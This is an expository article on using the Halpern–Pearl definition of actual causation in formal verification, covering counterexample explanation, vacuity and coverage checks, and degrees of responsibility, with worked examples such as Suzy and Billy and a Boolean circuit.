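# Actual causation and counterfactual checking over system models in formal verification

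## Traces, system models and the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause

Formal verification uses mathematical proof and exhaustive search to establish whether a system, such as a circuit, program or controller, behaves as its designers intended. Its best-known automatic technique is model checking. An engineer supplies a model of the system, usually a finite graph of states and transitions, and a specification, which is a requirement written in a formal logic. A program called a model checker then checks whether every possible run of the model meets the specification. If some run does not, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample, which engineers use for debugging.

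A counterexample shows that a system fails, but it can be long, and most of what happens in it may be unrelated to the failure. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) write that users of model checking know whether a specification holds, and have evidence for it, but usually don't understand why. To provide that understanding, many researchers have borrowed a definition of causation from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It covers actual causation, which relates particular events ("the faulty brakes caused this accident"), rather than general causal claims such as "smoking causes cancer".

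### Systems, traces and temporal logic

A reactive system keeps receiving inputs from its environment and responding with outputs, with no planned end. A trace is the sequence of inputs and outputs in one run, so it is usually infinite. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) models such a system as a finite set of states with a transition rule, which maps the current state and inputs to exactly one next state and one set of outputs. The model therefore determines how the rest of a run would have gone if an input had been different.

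Their running example is an arbiter, a component that decides which of two users may use a shared resource. User 1 requests the resource with the signal r1 and user 2 with r2, and the arbiter answers with the grants g1 and g2. The arbiter is biased towards user 1. It grants every request from user 1, but it gives user 2 grants only as long as user 1 has never made a request. In one of the arbiter's traces, r1, r2 and g1 are on at every step. This trace is infinite but has a short description because it is lasso-shaped, meaning it consists of a finite start (here empty) followed by a finite part that repeats forever.

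Engineers commonly write requirements on traces in linear temporal logic, or LTL. Its formulas combine signals with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and add operators that refer to later steps. In the standard semantics, which Finkbeiner (2025) sets out in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, the four main operators work as follows:

- *next* p holds at a step if p holds one step later;
- *eventually* p holds if p holds now or at some later step;
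- *always* p holds if p holds now and at every later step;
- p *until* q holds if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces do. The requirement *always* (r1 implies *eventually* g1) means that whenever user 1 makes a request, a grant follows, at once or later. The biased arbiter satisfies this requirement but not the same formula with r2 and g2. The trace in which r1, r2 and g1 are always on is a counterexample to the second formula.

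### Requirements on one trace and on several

A trace property is a set of traces. Every LTL formula defines one, namely the set of traces that satisfy it. A system satisfies a trace property if each of its traces lies in the set.

Some requirements do not have this form, and computer security supplies the usual examples. Suppose a system handles both secret and public signals, and an attacker sees only the public ones. Observational determinism is the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs show the same public outputs. If two such runs differ in public, the attacker learns something about the secrets. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, give a small machine that breaks the requirement. It has a secret input hi, a secret output ho and a public output lo, and it runs without public inputs. Two of its traces are:

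- t1: no signal at step 0, lo at step 1, both outputs from step 2 on;
- t2: hi at step 0, hi and ho at step 1, both outputs from step 2 on.

Traces t1 and t2 agree on the public inputs because there are none, but lo is on at step 1 of t1 and off at step 1 of t2. An attacker who watches lo can therefore tell whether the secret input was on.

Neither trace violates the requirement on its own, since a system whose only trace is t1 would meet it, as would a system whose only trace is t2. Therefore, no trace property can express observational determinism. If a set P of traces did, it would have to contain both t1 and t2, so a system with just these two traces would also pass, even though it violates observational determinism.

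Requirements of this wider kind are called hyperproperties, a term Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined in 2008. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Under the definitions in *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), a system with trace set T satisfies a trace property P if T is a subset of P, and a hyperproperty H if T is a member of H. The logic HyperLTL expresses many hyperproperties by putting quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula. With li for the public input, observational determinism becomes: for all traces π and π′, if *always* (li on π equals li on π′), then *always* (lo on π equals lo on π′). A counterexample is a pair of traces. Quantifiers can also alternate, as in "for every trace there is another with the same public signals and no secret input". A stronger logic, HyperQPTL, also quantifies over propositions.

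Questions about causes concern hyperproperties, because asking what would have happened had an input been different means comparing the observed trace with others. Causation is provably not a trace property. Comparing traces does not determine which of their differences matter, however, so one also needs a model of what depends on what.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. Each endogenous variable has one equation, which computes its value from the values of other variables. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. Most work assumes that the model is acyclic, meaning that one can order the endogenous variables so that each depends only on earlier ones. The context then determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

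The equals sign in these equations works like assignment in a programming language. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example X = U + Y, which sets X to 5 when U is 2 and Y is 3. An intervention, written X ← 7, replaces the equation for X with the constant 7 and recomputes the rest. Variables that depend on X may change, but the variables X depends on, here U and Y, keep their values.

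The actual and the imagined course of events share the same context and every equation that the intervention did not replace. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) object that this definition makes the two worlds as similar as possible, although people also reason about worlds that share less. They also object to the ban on cycles, which excludes many models of supply and demand. The similarity assumption seems reasonable in verification, where the question is typically what the same circuit would have done with one input changed. The ban on cycles is more of a practical problem, because reactive systems are full of feedback. The usual remedy is to give each variable a separate copy for each time step, so that influence runs only forward in time. Halpern and Pearl (2008) describe it in *Causes and Explanations* (the journal version dates from 2005).

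### The modified definition

The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test that lawyers use: A caused B if, but for A, B would not have happened. It fails when a backup would have produced B anyway. Halpern and Pearl apply the test while holding parts of the situation fixed.

The Halpern–Pearl definition has three versions: the 2001 original, the updated version in *Causes and Explanations*, and the modified version Halpern published in 2015. Halpern and Pass use the modified version in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) and consider it the simplest to state. Let φ be the effect, which may be any combination of statements about endogenous variables. Let X stand for one or more endogenous variables and x for their values. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a given model and context if three conditions hold.

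- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
- **AC2 (modified).** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other endogenous variables with actual values w, such that φ is false after the intervention X ← x′, W ← w.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set W, with its values, is called the contingency. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary conjuncts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause involves several variables, each of their values is called "part of a cause". *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses the same conditions in a contrastive form, where X = x *rather than* x′ causes φ *rather than* some φ′ incompatible with it.

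### Suzy and Billy

The standard test case comes from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Nearly everybody says that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not.

The model has five endogenous variables, each 0 or 1: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws), SH (Suzy's rock hits), BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) and BS (the bottle shatters). The context makes both children throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. The other equations are:

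- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, BH ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, Suzy doesn't throw, but BH switches to 1 and the bottle still shatters, so the test "no throw, no broken bottle" fails. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, so the third row holds BH at its actual value, 0, and the bottle survives. This satisfies AC2 with W = {BH}. AC1 clearly holds, and AC3 holds because the candidate is a single variable, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

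The same procedure does not work for Billy's throw. To make the shattering depend on his throw, one would have to set SH to 0, but its actual value is 1. Whichever variables one freezes at their actual values, the bottle shatters whether or not he throws.

It can look arbitrary to hold BH at 0 when the equations would make it 1. The same situation arises in hardware, though, and there the need is easier to see. Coenen and colleagues write equations for the first steps of their machine, among them lo1 = not hi0 and lo2 = (not hi1) or (not lo1), where the digit is the time step. Suppose the secret input is off at step 0 and on at step 1. Then lo1 = 1 and lo2 = 0, so the public output was on at one of these two steps. Did the absence of hi at step 0 cause that? With hi0 ← 1, lo1 drops to 0, but lo2 rises to 1 as a result, and the effect remains. If one holds lo2 at its actual 0, the effect disappears,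 and hi0 = 0 is a cause. (Strictly, only endogenous variables can be causes. Coenen and colleagues treat inputs as exogenous and intervene on them anyway; an extra variable that copies each input, as ST copies the context, would remove the difficulty.)

No run of the machine has hi on at steps 0 and 1 and lo off at steps 1 and 2, so evaluating this contingency requires altering the machine to let an output override the transition rule. Coenen and colleagues conclude that a definition of actual causes for reactive systems has to involve modifying the system itself, and point out that most earlier work on causes in traces left contingencies out.

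Some useful explanations do not require this. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe study sufficient reasons, which are sets of events that guarantee the outcome whatever else happens. In the bottle story, "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws" are each a minimal sufficient reason. Knowing this helps somebody who wants the bottle broken again, but it does not identify who broke it.

### The earlier version, and how it differs

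In the modified version, a contingency may only freeze variables at their actual values, whereas the two earlier versions also allow values that never occurred. AC1 and AC3 are unchanged, and the updated AC2 is as follows:

- **AC2 (updated).** One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and choose values x′ for X and w′ for W, actual or not, such that:
  - **(a)** φ is false after X ← x′, W ← w′;
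  - **(b)** φ is true whenever X keeps its actual value x, any selection of the variables in W takes its values from w′, and any selection of the variables in Z returns to its actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency. Part (b) is needed because a free choice of w′ can make almost anything pass (a). In the bottle story, we can now suppose that Billy does not throw. With BT ← 0, the bottle shatters exactly when Suzy throws, and no setting considered in (b) keeps it whole if she throws, so her throw is a cause. For Billy, the contingency ST ← 0 passes (a) but fails (b), because the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH is reset to its actual value of 0.

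The original version of 2001 had a weaker (b), which tested only the whole of W at once. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where this version identifies the wrong cause. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the contingency "B shoots and C does not", the prisoner's death depends on A, so the original version makes A's loading a cause of death even though B never fired the gun. The updated version also tests C's change alone. With C's shot removed and B still not shooting, the prisoner lives, so (b) fails and A's loading is not a cause.

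All three versions agree whenever a single variable passes the but-for test. In other cases the modified version is stricter. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier versions, but the converse does not hold. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, nobody has poisoned it, and the man survives. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of his survival, because if the coffee had been poisoned, he would have died without it. Under the modified version, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are a cause. The modified version's result is closer to what most people would say, although Halpern allows that intuitions about the joint cause may differ.

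The earlier versions remain in use. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that applications to verification had relied on the updated version, and keeps it for that reason. The updated version also suits the causal models in these applications, which Chockler observes typically have no equations among their internal variables; the variables are just the values of signals in various states. Freezing a variable in such a model has no effect, because no intervention on another variable would have changed it. The modified definition then reduces to the but-for test on minimal sets of variables, whereas the updated one still identifies individual signals as causes. The number of variables in the smallest contingency also determines a signal's degree of responsibility, which measures how much it matters.

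### When the model leaves out who hit first

If we remove SH and BH from the bottle story and keep one equation, BS = ST or BT, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable, so no definition based only on this model can tell them apart. Under the updated version, both throws are causes. Under the modified version, neither throw is a cause by itself, because the bottle shatters if either child throws, and freezing other variables at their actual values does not change that. Only the two throws together form a cause. The events are the same as before, but the modified version no longer counts Suzy's throw as a cause, and the updated version now counts Billy's as one.

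Halpern and Pearl draw the moral that a model can favour one candidate over another only if it contains some variable whose value depends on which of them did the work. They regard this dependence on the model as a strength, since it moves the dispute to the question of which model describes the situation better. They also raise the obvious complaint against themselves, that SH and BH smuggle the answer in. Their reply is a model that names nobody. Let Ti mean that somebody throws at step i, Hi that a rock hits the intact bottle at step i, and BSi that the bottle is in pieces by step i. Then the same two equations hold at every step:

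- Hi = Ti and not BSi−1
- BSi = BSi−1 or Hi

Suzy throws at step 1, Billy at step 2, and nobody at step 3. If we set T1 to 0 and hold H2 at its actual value of 0, the bottle is whole at step 3. Setting T2 to 0 does not change the outcome, no matter which variables we hold fixed. Suzy's throw is again the only cause, but here the asymmetry comes from the timing alone.

This reply is fairly convincing for verification, because the time-indexed model is in effect a small reactive system with T as its input, and engineers usually have such a model before anybody asks about causes. But the modeller still has to choose which signals the model contains and which of them a contingency may override. There is also no proof that any version of the definition is the right one. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue for that, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is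 useful.

Each method's usefulness has to be judged separately, and it helps to ask what the method computes, what model of the system it needs, and what its result adds to checking traces one at a time. For the machine of Coenen and colleagues, the computation returns one event, the absence of the secret input at step 0. It needs the machine's equations and must be allowed to override an output. Checking the observed trace alone would have shown that the public output came on, but would not have connected it to the secret.

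## Marking the cause of a failure on a hardware trace

The Halpern–Pearl definition can also help when no model of the system is available. RuleBase PE, IBM's platform for verifying hardware designs, applies a version of the definition to every counterexample. The platform displays the trace as a timing diagram, with a row for each signal and a column for each time step, and puts red dots on the values that caused the failure. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) defines these causes and gives an algorithm for finding them.

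They had in mind a verification engineer who checks a circuit that somebody else designed. She doesn't repair the circuit, but she needs to know at which step the specification fails and which of its conditions is to blame. If the specification is "ERROR never occurs", she can find the failure by scanning one row of the diagram. Finding it is much harder for a requirement such as "after a transaction ends, no new one may start until its status is valid and READY is on", which relates several signals at several steps.

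### The trace as a causal model

Each pair of a signal and a time step is a variable with the value 0 or 1, and the effect to be explained is the first failure of the formula. No equations link the variables, so one can switch any value in the trace without changing the others and then only has to check whether the formula holds on the altered trace.

The definition considers only switches that could help make the formula true. A signal occurs positively in a formula if it is under an even number of negations, and negatively otherwise; the left side of an implication counts as negated. A pair has a *bottom value* if its signal is off and occurs positively, or is on and occurs negatively. In *always* (req implies *eventually* grant), the bottom values are the requests that are on and the grants that are off.

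Let k be the first step at which the formula has definitely failed, so that no continuation of the trace could still satisfy it. (If *eventually* p fails, there is no such step, and k is infinite.) A pair is *critical* if switching it alone removes this failure, so that the formula becomes true or is at least still undecided at step k. A pair is a *cause* if there is a set A of other bottom-valued pairs such that:

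- the formula still fails by step k after one switches every pair in A;
- the pair is critical on that altered trace.

The set A is the contingency. Suppose the formula is *always* (a and b and c), and all three signals are off throughout. The formula fails at step 0, and switching on just one signal would not prevent this. If b and c were on at step 0, however, the failure there would depend on a, so a at step 0 is a cause. By the same reasoning, so are b and c.

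These contingencies use values that never occurred, as the earlier versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition allow. Allowing such values produced a wrong cause in the loaded-gun example, but it causes fewer problems here. If each signal occurs only positively or only negatively, switching bottom values can never turn the formula from true to false, so a formula that fails after all the switches in A also fails after any subset of them. In that case, the additional test in the updated version changes nothing.

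Under the modified version, a, b and c would instead form one joint cause. Meng uses this version in *Revisiting Causality of Violations to LTL Formulae in Counterexamples* to compute all causes up to a chosen size. In a comparison on varied specifications and counterexamples, these causes covered the red dots in most cases and were stronger in some.

### An approximation in one pass

Computing the exact set of causes is NP-complete. Testing one contingency takes only two evaluations of the formula, but the number of contingencies grows exponentially with the number of bottom-valued pairs. Engineers use RuleBase interactively, so it computes an approximation instead.

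The algorithm first rewrites the formula so that negations stand only directly in front of signals. For example, "p implies q" becomes "(not p) or q". It then starts with the whole formula at step 0 and works inwards. A subformula that is true at the current step produces no marks. A false one produces marks as follows:

- **p** or **not p**, for a signal p: mark p at this step.
- **p and q**: take the marks of whichever parts are false.
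- **p or q**: take the marks of both parts.
- ***next* p**: take the marks of p at the next step.
- ***always* p**: if p is false at this step, take its marks here; otherwise move to the next step and repeat.
- **p *until* q**: take the marks of q here. If p is false here too, add its marks; if p is true, add the marks of p *until* q at the next step, if there is one.

*Eventually* q is equivalent to "true *until* q", so it produces marks for q at every remaining step. If the trace is lasso-shaped, the algorithm first writes out the repeating part n + 1 times, where n is the length of the formula, and afterwards moves the marks back to the first copy. It evaluates each subformula at most once per step, so the work grows linearly with the length of the trace and with the length of the formula.

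The following trace violates the requirement *always* (req implies *eventually* grant) because the second request never receives a grant. The algorithm marks the values shown in bold.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (repeats forever) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| req | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| grant | 0 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The rewritten formula is *always* ((not req) or *eventually* grant). At step 0 there is a request, but a grant follows at step 1, so the part inside *always* is true and the algorithm moves on. At step 1 there is no request, so that part is true again. At step 2, "not req" and "*eventually* grant" are both false. The algorithm marks the request because "not req" is false, and it marks the missing grant at step 2 and at every repetition of step 3 because "*eventually* grant" is false. In this case the marks are exactly the causes. Removing the marked request would satisfy the formula,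 as would adding a grant at any marked step. The missing grant at step 0 is also a bottom value, but the algorithm doesn't mark it because adding a grant there would not satisfy the formula.

### Where the marks and the definition part

The algorithm can mark values that are not causes, because it treats every false subformula it reaches as relevant. Beer and colleagues give the example a *until* (b *until* c), on a trace where a is on at step 0 and every signal is off afterwards. The formula fails at step 1. The algorithm marks b at step 0, among other values, but this is not a cause. Switching b on at step 0 would help only if b *until* c held at step 1, but then the whole formula would be true anyway, because a is on at step 0.

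They also state a theorem that the marks include every exact cause, but the rule for *always*, as printed, does not quite achieve this. Suppose the trace in the table had another request at step 3, before the repeating part begins. Since k is infinite, that request is also a cause by the definition. Switching off the request at step 2 makes the failure depend on the one at step 3. But the algorithm stops at step 2 and never marks the later request. This probably matters little to an engineer, who typically wants to see the first failure and has found it.

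In Beer and colleagues' examples, which they based on real-world specifications, the marks matched the definition exactly. Chockler, who helped design the method, later wrote that the two coincide "on all but contrived examples". The computation was usually fast. A condition on signals at a single step took less than 2 seconds on traces of up to 5,000 steps, and a formula of the same form as the request example took 20 seconds on 5,000 steps. The requirement about transactions took 70 seconds on only 1,000 steps, which seems slow for an interactive tool.

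RuleBase users told the developers that they found the dots helpful and relied on them. Beer and colleagues write that the dots substantially reduce the time needed to understand a counterexample, but report no measurements. The commercial releases also ran an older version of the algorithm.

### What the trace leaves out

The method needs only the trace and the formula, so its running time does not depend on the size of the circuit, which is usually much larger than the trace. It also works with any model checker. RuleBase offers several checking engines, and the same procedure handles the counterexamples from all of them. It could also handle a trace from a simulator.

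However, the method does not check whether the system could produce the altered traces. In the biased arbiter's trace, r1, r2 and g1 are on at every step, which violates *always* (r2 implies *eventually* g2). The method would put dots on r2 and g2. User 2 gets no grant because of user 1's request, but r1 can never receive a dot because it does not occur in the formula. The method also accepts "g2 comes on at step 5" as an alternative, although this arbiter could not have responded that way to these inputs. The dots show which values make the formula false, but finding out why the system produced those values requires examining the design.

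### Searching for the closest successful run

A tool called explain does use the system to find a run of the same program that satisfies the specification and is as similar as possible to a given failing run. It then reports the differences between the two runs. *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2004) introduced the method for C programs, and the journal version (Groce, Chaki and colleagues, 2006) extended it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an effect depends on a cause if the effect is also absent in the most similar situations without the cause.

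To make runs comparable, the underlying model checker, CBMC, unrolls every loop up to a fixed bound and gives each assignment in the program its own variable. Every run within the bound is then a list of values for the same variables. The distance d(a, b) between runs a and b is the number of variables whose values differ. A solver finds a run that satisfies the program's constraints and the specification, with the smallest possible distance to the failing run.

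One example is a small program that should find the least and greatest of three numbers. A faulty line stores a new minimum in the variable *most* instead of *least*. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the program ends with *least* = 1 and *most* = 0, which violates the requirement *least* ≤ *most*. The solver finds a successful run with the inputs 1, 1 and 1, which differs from the failing run in five variables. Two of these hold values that the successful run never uses. Δ-slicing then removes such differences by letting a changed variable return to its old value if the specification doesn't depend on the change. The three remaining differences are the second input, the result of the test that guards the faulty line, and the final value of *most*.

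Groce proves that the error causally depends, in Lewis's sense, on the failing run differing from the successful one in at least one of the reported values. This result is weaker than it sounds because the proof works for any successful run. Choosing the closest one only keeps the list of differences short.

The main test used a 173-line component of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on US commercial aircraft. The component comes in 41 faulty versions, and the available specification exposed the errors in five. In one version, a comparison used > instead of ≥. The violated requirement had the form "if P, then not Q", and explain first found a successful run in which P was false, which did not help locate the error. After the user added the assumption that P holds, the first computed value to change was on the faulty line. Groce, Kroening and Lerda (2004) describe a similar session in *Understanding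 Counterexamples with explain*. After they corrected the comparison, the model checker found no further violation.

Groce and colleagues compared explanations using a score between 0 and 1. The score measures how much of the program an ideal reader could skip if she started from the reported lines and followed dependencies until she reached the fault.

| Report given to the reader | Average score, five TCAS versions |
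|---|---|
| Counterexample alone | 0.42 |
| explain, no added assumptions, before slicing | 0.61 |
| explain, no added assumptions, after slicing | 0.18 |
| explain, assumptions added where needed, after slicing | 0.91 |

The score of 0.18 shows how much the result depends on which successful run is chosen. In four of the five versions, the faulty line had changed only as a side effect of a different input, and slicing removed the line. All four needed an added assumption. In three of them, a tool could generate the assumption from the form of the requirement, but the fourth also required somebody to know that runs with TCAS switched off were irrelevant.

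The method also worked on a larger program, 2,987 lines from the kernel of the real-time operating system µC/OS-II. CBMC found a locking error in this code that was not on the developers' list of known problems. The counterexample was more than 450 lines long. In 62 seconds, the explain tool reduced it to four lines that pointed to the branch where a return statement was missing.

Because explain compares only runs that the program can produce, it can show that the system could have behaved differently, which the red dots cannot. But it needs the program and a human to judge whether the successful run is a sensible comparison. It also has no contingencies, so it handles backup causes badly. In the bottle story, the bottle stays whole only if neither child throws, so the differences would include Billy's throw as well as Suzy's.

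Some newer methods combine Halpern and Pearl's approach with access to the system. *Searching for actual causes* (2025) presents search algorithms that use an oracle, such as a simulation, to check whether the effect still occurs in each altered situation. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024), Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues compute causes that are temporal properties rather than individual values on a trace.

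## Which parts of a system make a specification true

When a specification fails, the engineer has a counterexample to study, but when it passes, most model checkers report success and stop. The pass may be misleading, because the specification can be weaker than the engineer intended, or the model can lack the behaviour that the specification is about. Engineers look for such cases by repeating the verification after a small change to either the specification (a vacuity check) or the system (a coverage check).

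### Vacuity

A system that never sends a request satisfies the requirement *always* (req implies *eventually* grant), even if it never gives a grant. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. Chockler quotes a report in which IBM engineers wrote that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

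The standard test, from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, replaces one part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is "false" for a part that occurs positively and "true" for a part that occurs negatively. If the system also satisfies the stricter formula, the replaced part was irrelevant. In the example, replacing "*eventually* grant" with "false" leaves *always* (not req), which a system without requests satisfies. Replacing req with "true" leaves *always* *eventually* grant, which a system satisfies if it keeps giving grants regardless of requests.

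How hard the check is depends on the logic and on the exact definition of vacuity. For LTL, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a definition under which detecting vacuity is in the same complexity class as model checking. The check can be harder than model checking for CTL, a branching-time logic whose formulas refer to some or all of the paths from a state. Model checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a part that occurs several times in the formula matters is co-NP-complete. *LASA* (2025) restates this result in a study of security properties written with the help of language models.

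Vacuity checks are now standard in commercial model checkers. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* documents one in a current verification tool and recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode can flag correct rules. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that the hand-written tests that AI agents' work must pass have no equivalent check, so vacuous passes recur there unnoticed.

As Chockler observes, the vacuity test is a but-for test on the parts of a formula, and like other but-for tests, it can miss a part that matters when another part can take its place. Suppose the specification is *always* (p or q), and both signals are on in every state. The check flags both p and q as irrelevant, although the specification requires at least one of them to be on in every state. Under the contingency that p is off, the result depends on q, and vice versa.

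### Coverage, and what it means to flip a label

Coverage checks keep the formula and alter the model, which is a graph of states, each labeled with the signals that are on. A state is *covered* with respect to a signal if flipping only that signal in only that state makes the specification false. This is also a but-for test. The simplest algorithm flips one label, reruns the model checker, and repeats this for every state.

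Uncovered states suggest a gap in the specification or a redundancy in the design. If two grants follow a request, neither grant is covered, because the other still answers the request. The engineer may have forgotten to require that the number of grants matches the number of requests, or the second grant may be unnecessary. In industry, coverage checks have found design errors that earlier verification missed.

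Flipping the grant label in a state corresponds to the grant wire carrying the wrong value whenever the system is in that state. The transitions between states don't change, so the flip resembles a permanent fault in the logic that produces one output. A variant called node coverage flips the label on a single visit to the state, which is closer to a temporary disturbance. Flipping an input such as req instead models a request that the system fails to detect.

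In all these cases, the rest of the model stays the same. A real user who misses a grant might ask again, but the altered graph cannot represent this because no equation connects one label to another. This makes the test simple to run, but coverage therefore measures what the specification is sensitive to rather than what would happen after a real fault.

### Grading the uncovered states

Coverage gives a yes-or-no answer, and many useful states get a "no". Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, a preprint from 2003, replace the but-for test with a version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. A state is a cause of the pass, with respect to a signal, if there is a set of other states such that:

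- flipping the signal in all of those other states leaves the specification true;
- flipping it in this state as well makes the specification false.

The state's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(1+k), where k is the size of the smallest such set. If no such set exists, the degree is 0. A covered state needs no other changes, so its degree is 1.

An election illustrates the measure. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because the result would have changed without that vote. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter has degree 1/6. These eleven degrees add up to 11/6, so they are not shares of a whole, unlike Shapley values in game theory, which divide a fixed total.

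Chockler and colleagues apply the measure to the CTL formula EX p, which means that some successor of the initial state satisfies p. Suppose there are two successors and both satisfy p. Neither is covered, but switching p off in one makes the result depend on the other, so each has degree 1/2. If there are 100 such successors, still none is covered, but each has degree 1/100, because p has to be switched off in the other 99 before the result depends on it.

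The request formula can produce all three kinds of result in one system. Suppose the system gives a grant before any request and then splits into two branches. On the first branch a request is followed by three grants, and on the second by only one.

| State | Covered? | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Grant before any request | no | 0 |
| Each of the three grants on the first branch | no | 1/3 |
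| The single grant on the second branch | yes | 1 |

Arguably, only the first of the three grants answers the request, and the later ones do nothing. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues proposed a second definition of coverage in 1999 that counts only the first state that fulfils an "eventually" or "until". Chockler and colleagues show that this case has the same structure as the bottle story, with the first grant as Suzy's rock and the later grants as Billy's. If the model has extra variables that record where the request is first fulfilled, the first grant is the only cause. However, the second definition depends on how the engineer writes the formula, so two equivalent formulas can give different coverage.

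### A worked circuit

The definition also applies to Boolean circuits. Take the circuit

(X and Y) or (X and Z) or (Y and Z) or (X and U)

with all four inputs on, so that the output is on. Switching off any single input leaves the output on, so no input passes the but-for test. To find an input's degree, one looks for the fewest other inputs to switch off first so that the output stays on but now depends on the input in question.

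| Input | Switch off first | What keeps the output on | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | X and Z, X and U | 1/2 |
| Y | X | Y and Z | 1/2 |
| Z | X | Y and Z | 1/2 |
| U | Y and Z | X and U | 1/3 |

The correct degree for X is 1/2, not the 1/3 given in the preprint. The preprint's value relies on the fact that two of Y, Z and U can be switched off without changing the output, but the definition uses the smallest set, and switching off Y alone is enough.

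The preprint's definition has a more serious weakness. Like the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, it tests each contingency only as a whole, so it also gives the wrong result for the loaded gun. As a circuit, this example is (A and B) or C, where A is loading the gun, A and C are on, and B is off. Under the contingency that switches B on and C off, A gets a degree of 1/3, even though loading the gun did not cause the death. Under the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, A's degree is 0.

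### Redundancy as a safety margin

Designers of fault-tolerant systems duplicate components so that one can take over if another fails. For them, a covered state is a problem because it has degree 1 and is a single point of failure, where one fault is enough to violate the specification. Chockler and colleagues suggest that a designer could require every state to have a degree of at most 1/3, so that each has at least two backups. A degree of 1/100 may mean that the system has far more backups than it needs. On this reading, the second and third grants in the example are useful after all, which is a reason to prefer the first definition of coverage when reliability matters.

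The reading depends on label flips representing faults reasonably well. Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, treat faults as one kind of change to a finite-state system. They use the relations between such changes to improve specifications and to reason about the coverage of fault-tolerant circuits. They support the approach with experiments.

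### The cost of computing responsibility

One can translate a CTL model-checking problem into a circuit. Each input is the value of one signal in one state, and the output is the model checker's verdict. For EX p at a state with two successors, the circuit is "p in the first or p in the second". A circuit's size is proportional to the size of the state graph times the length of the formula, so computing responsibility is harder than the translation.

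Deciding whether an input is a cause is NP-complete. Computing its degree is complete for FP^NP[log n], the class of functions that a polynomial-time program can compute with about log n queries to a solver for NP problems. The upper bound comes from a binary search. Each query tests whether the degree is at least 1/i for some middle value of i, and the answer halves the range of possible degrees. For the lower bound, Chockler and colleagues encode the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, the largest set of points all connected to each other. Each change in the contingency removes a point, and the chosen input becomes critical once the remaining points form a clique.

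These results rule out an efficient general algorithm, unless P equals NP, but engineers rarely need exact degrees. For a fixed k, one can test whether a degree is at least 1/k by trying every set of up to k − 1 other inputs, which takes on the order of n^k time for n inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 1/3, this means trying about half a million sets for each input. Chockler writes that the full computation is intractable for all but very small systems, but that a threshold makes it manageable for real ones.

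The other easy case is a read-once formula, in which each variable appears only once. The circuit is then a tree, so an algorithm can compute the degree in linear time by working up from the leaves. (On the loaded-gun circuit, the algorithm in the preprint returns 0 for A, which agrees with the updated definition but not with the preprint's own.) Few specifications are read-once, although any formula becomes read-once if each occurrence of a variable is given a new name.

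Giving each occurrence of a variable its own name can change the degrees of responsibility. In (p and q) or (p and r), when all variables are true, p has degree 1. Renaming its two occurrences p0 and p1 gives each a degree of 1/2. Chockler and colleagues argue that the renamed formula is the better model when separate processes handle the occurrences and can fail independently. If both occurrences are readings of the same wire, the original formula is the right one.

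### Choosing which unknowns to fill in

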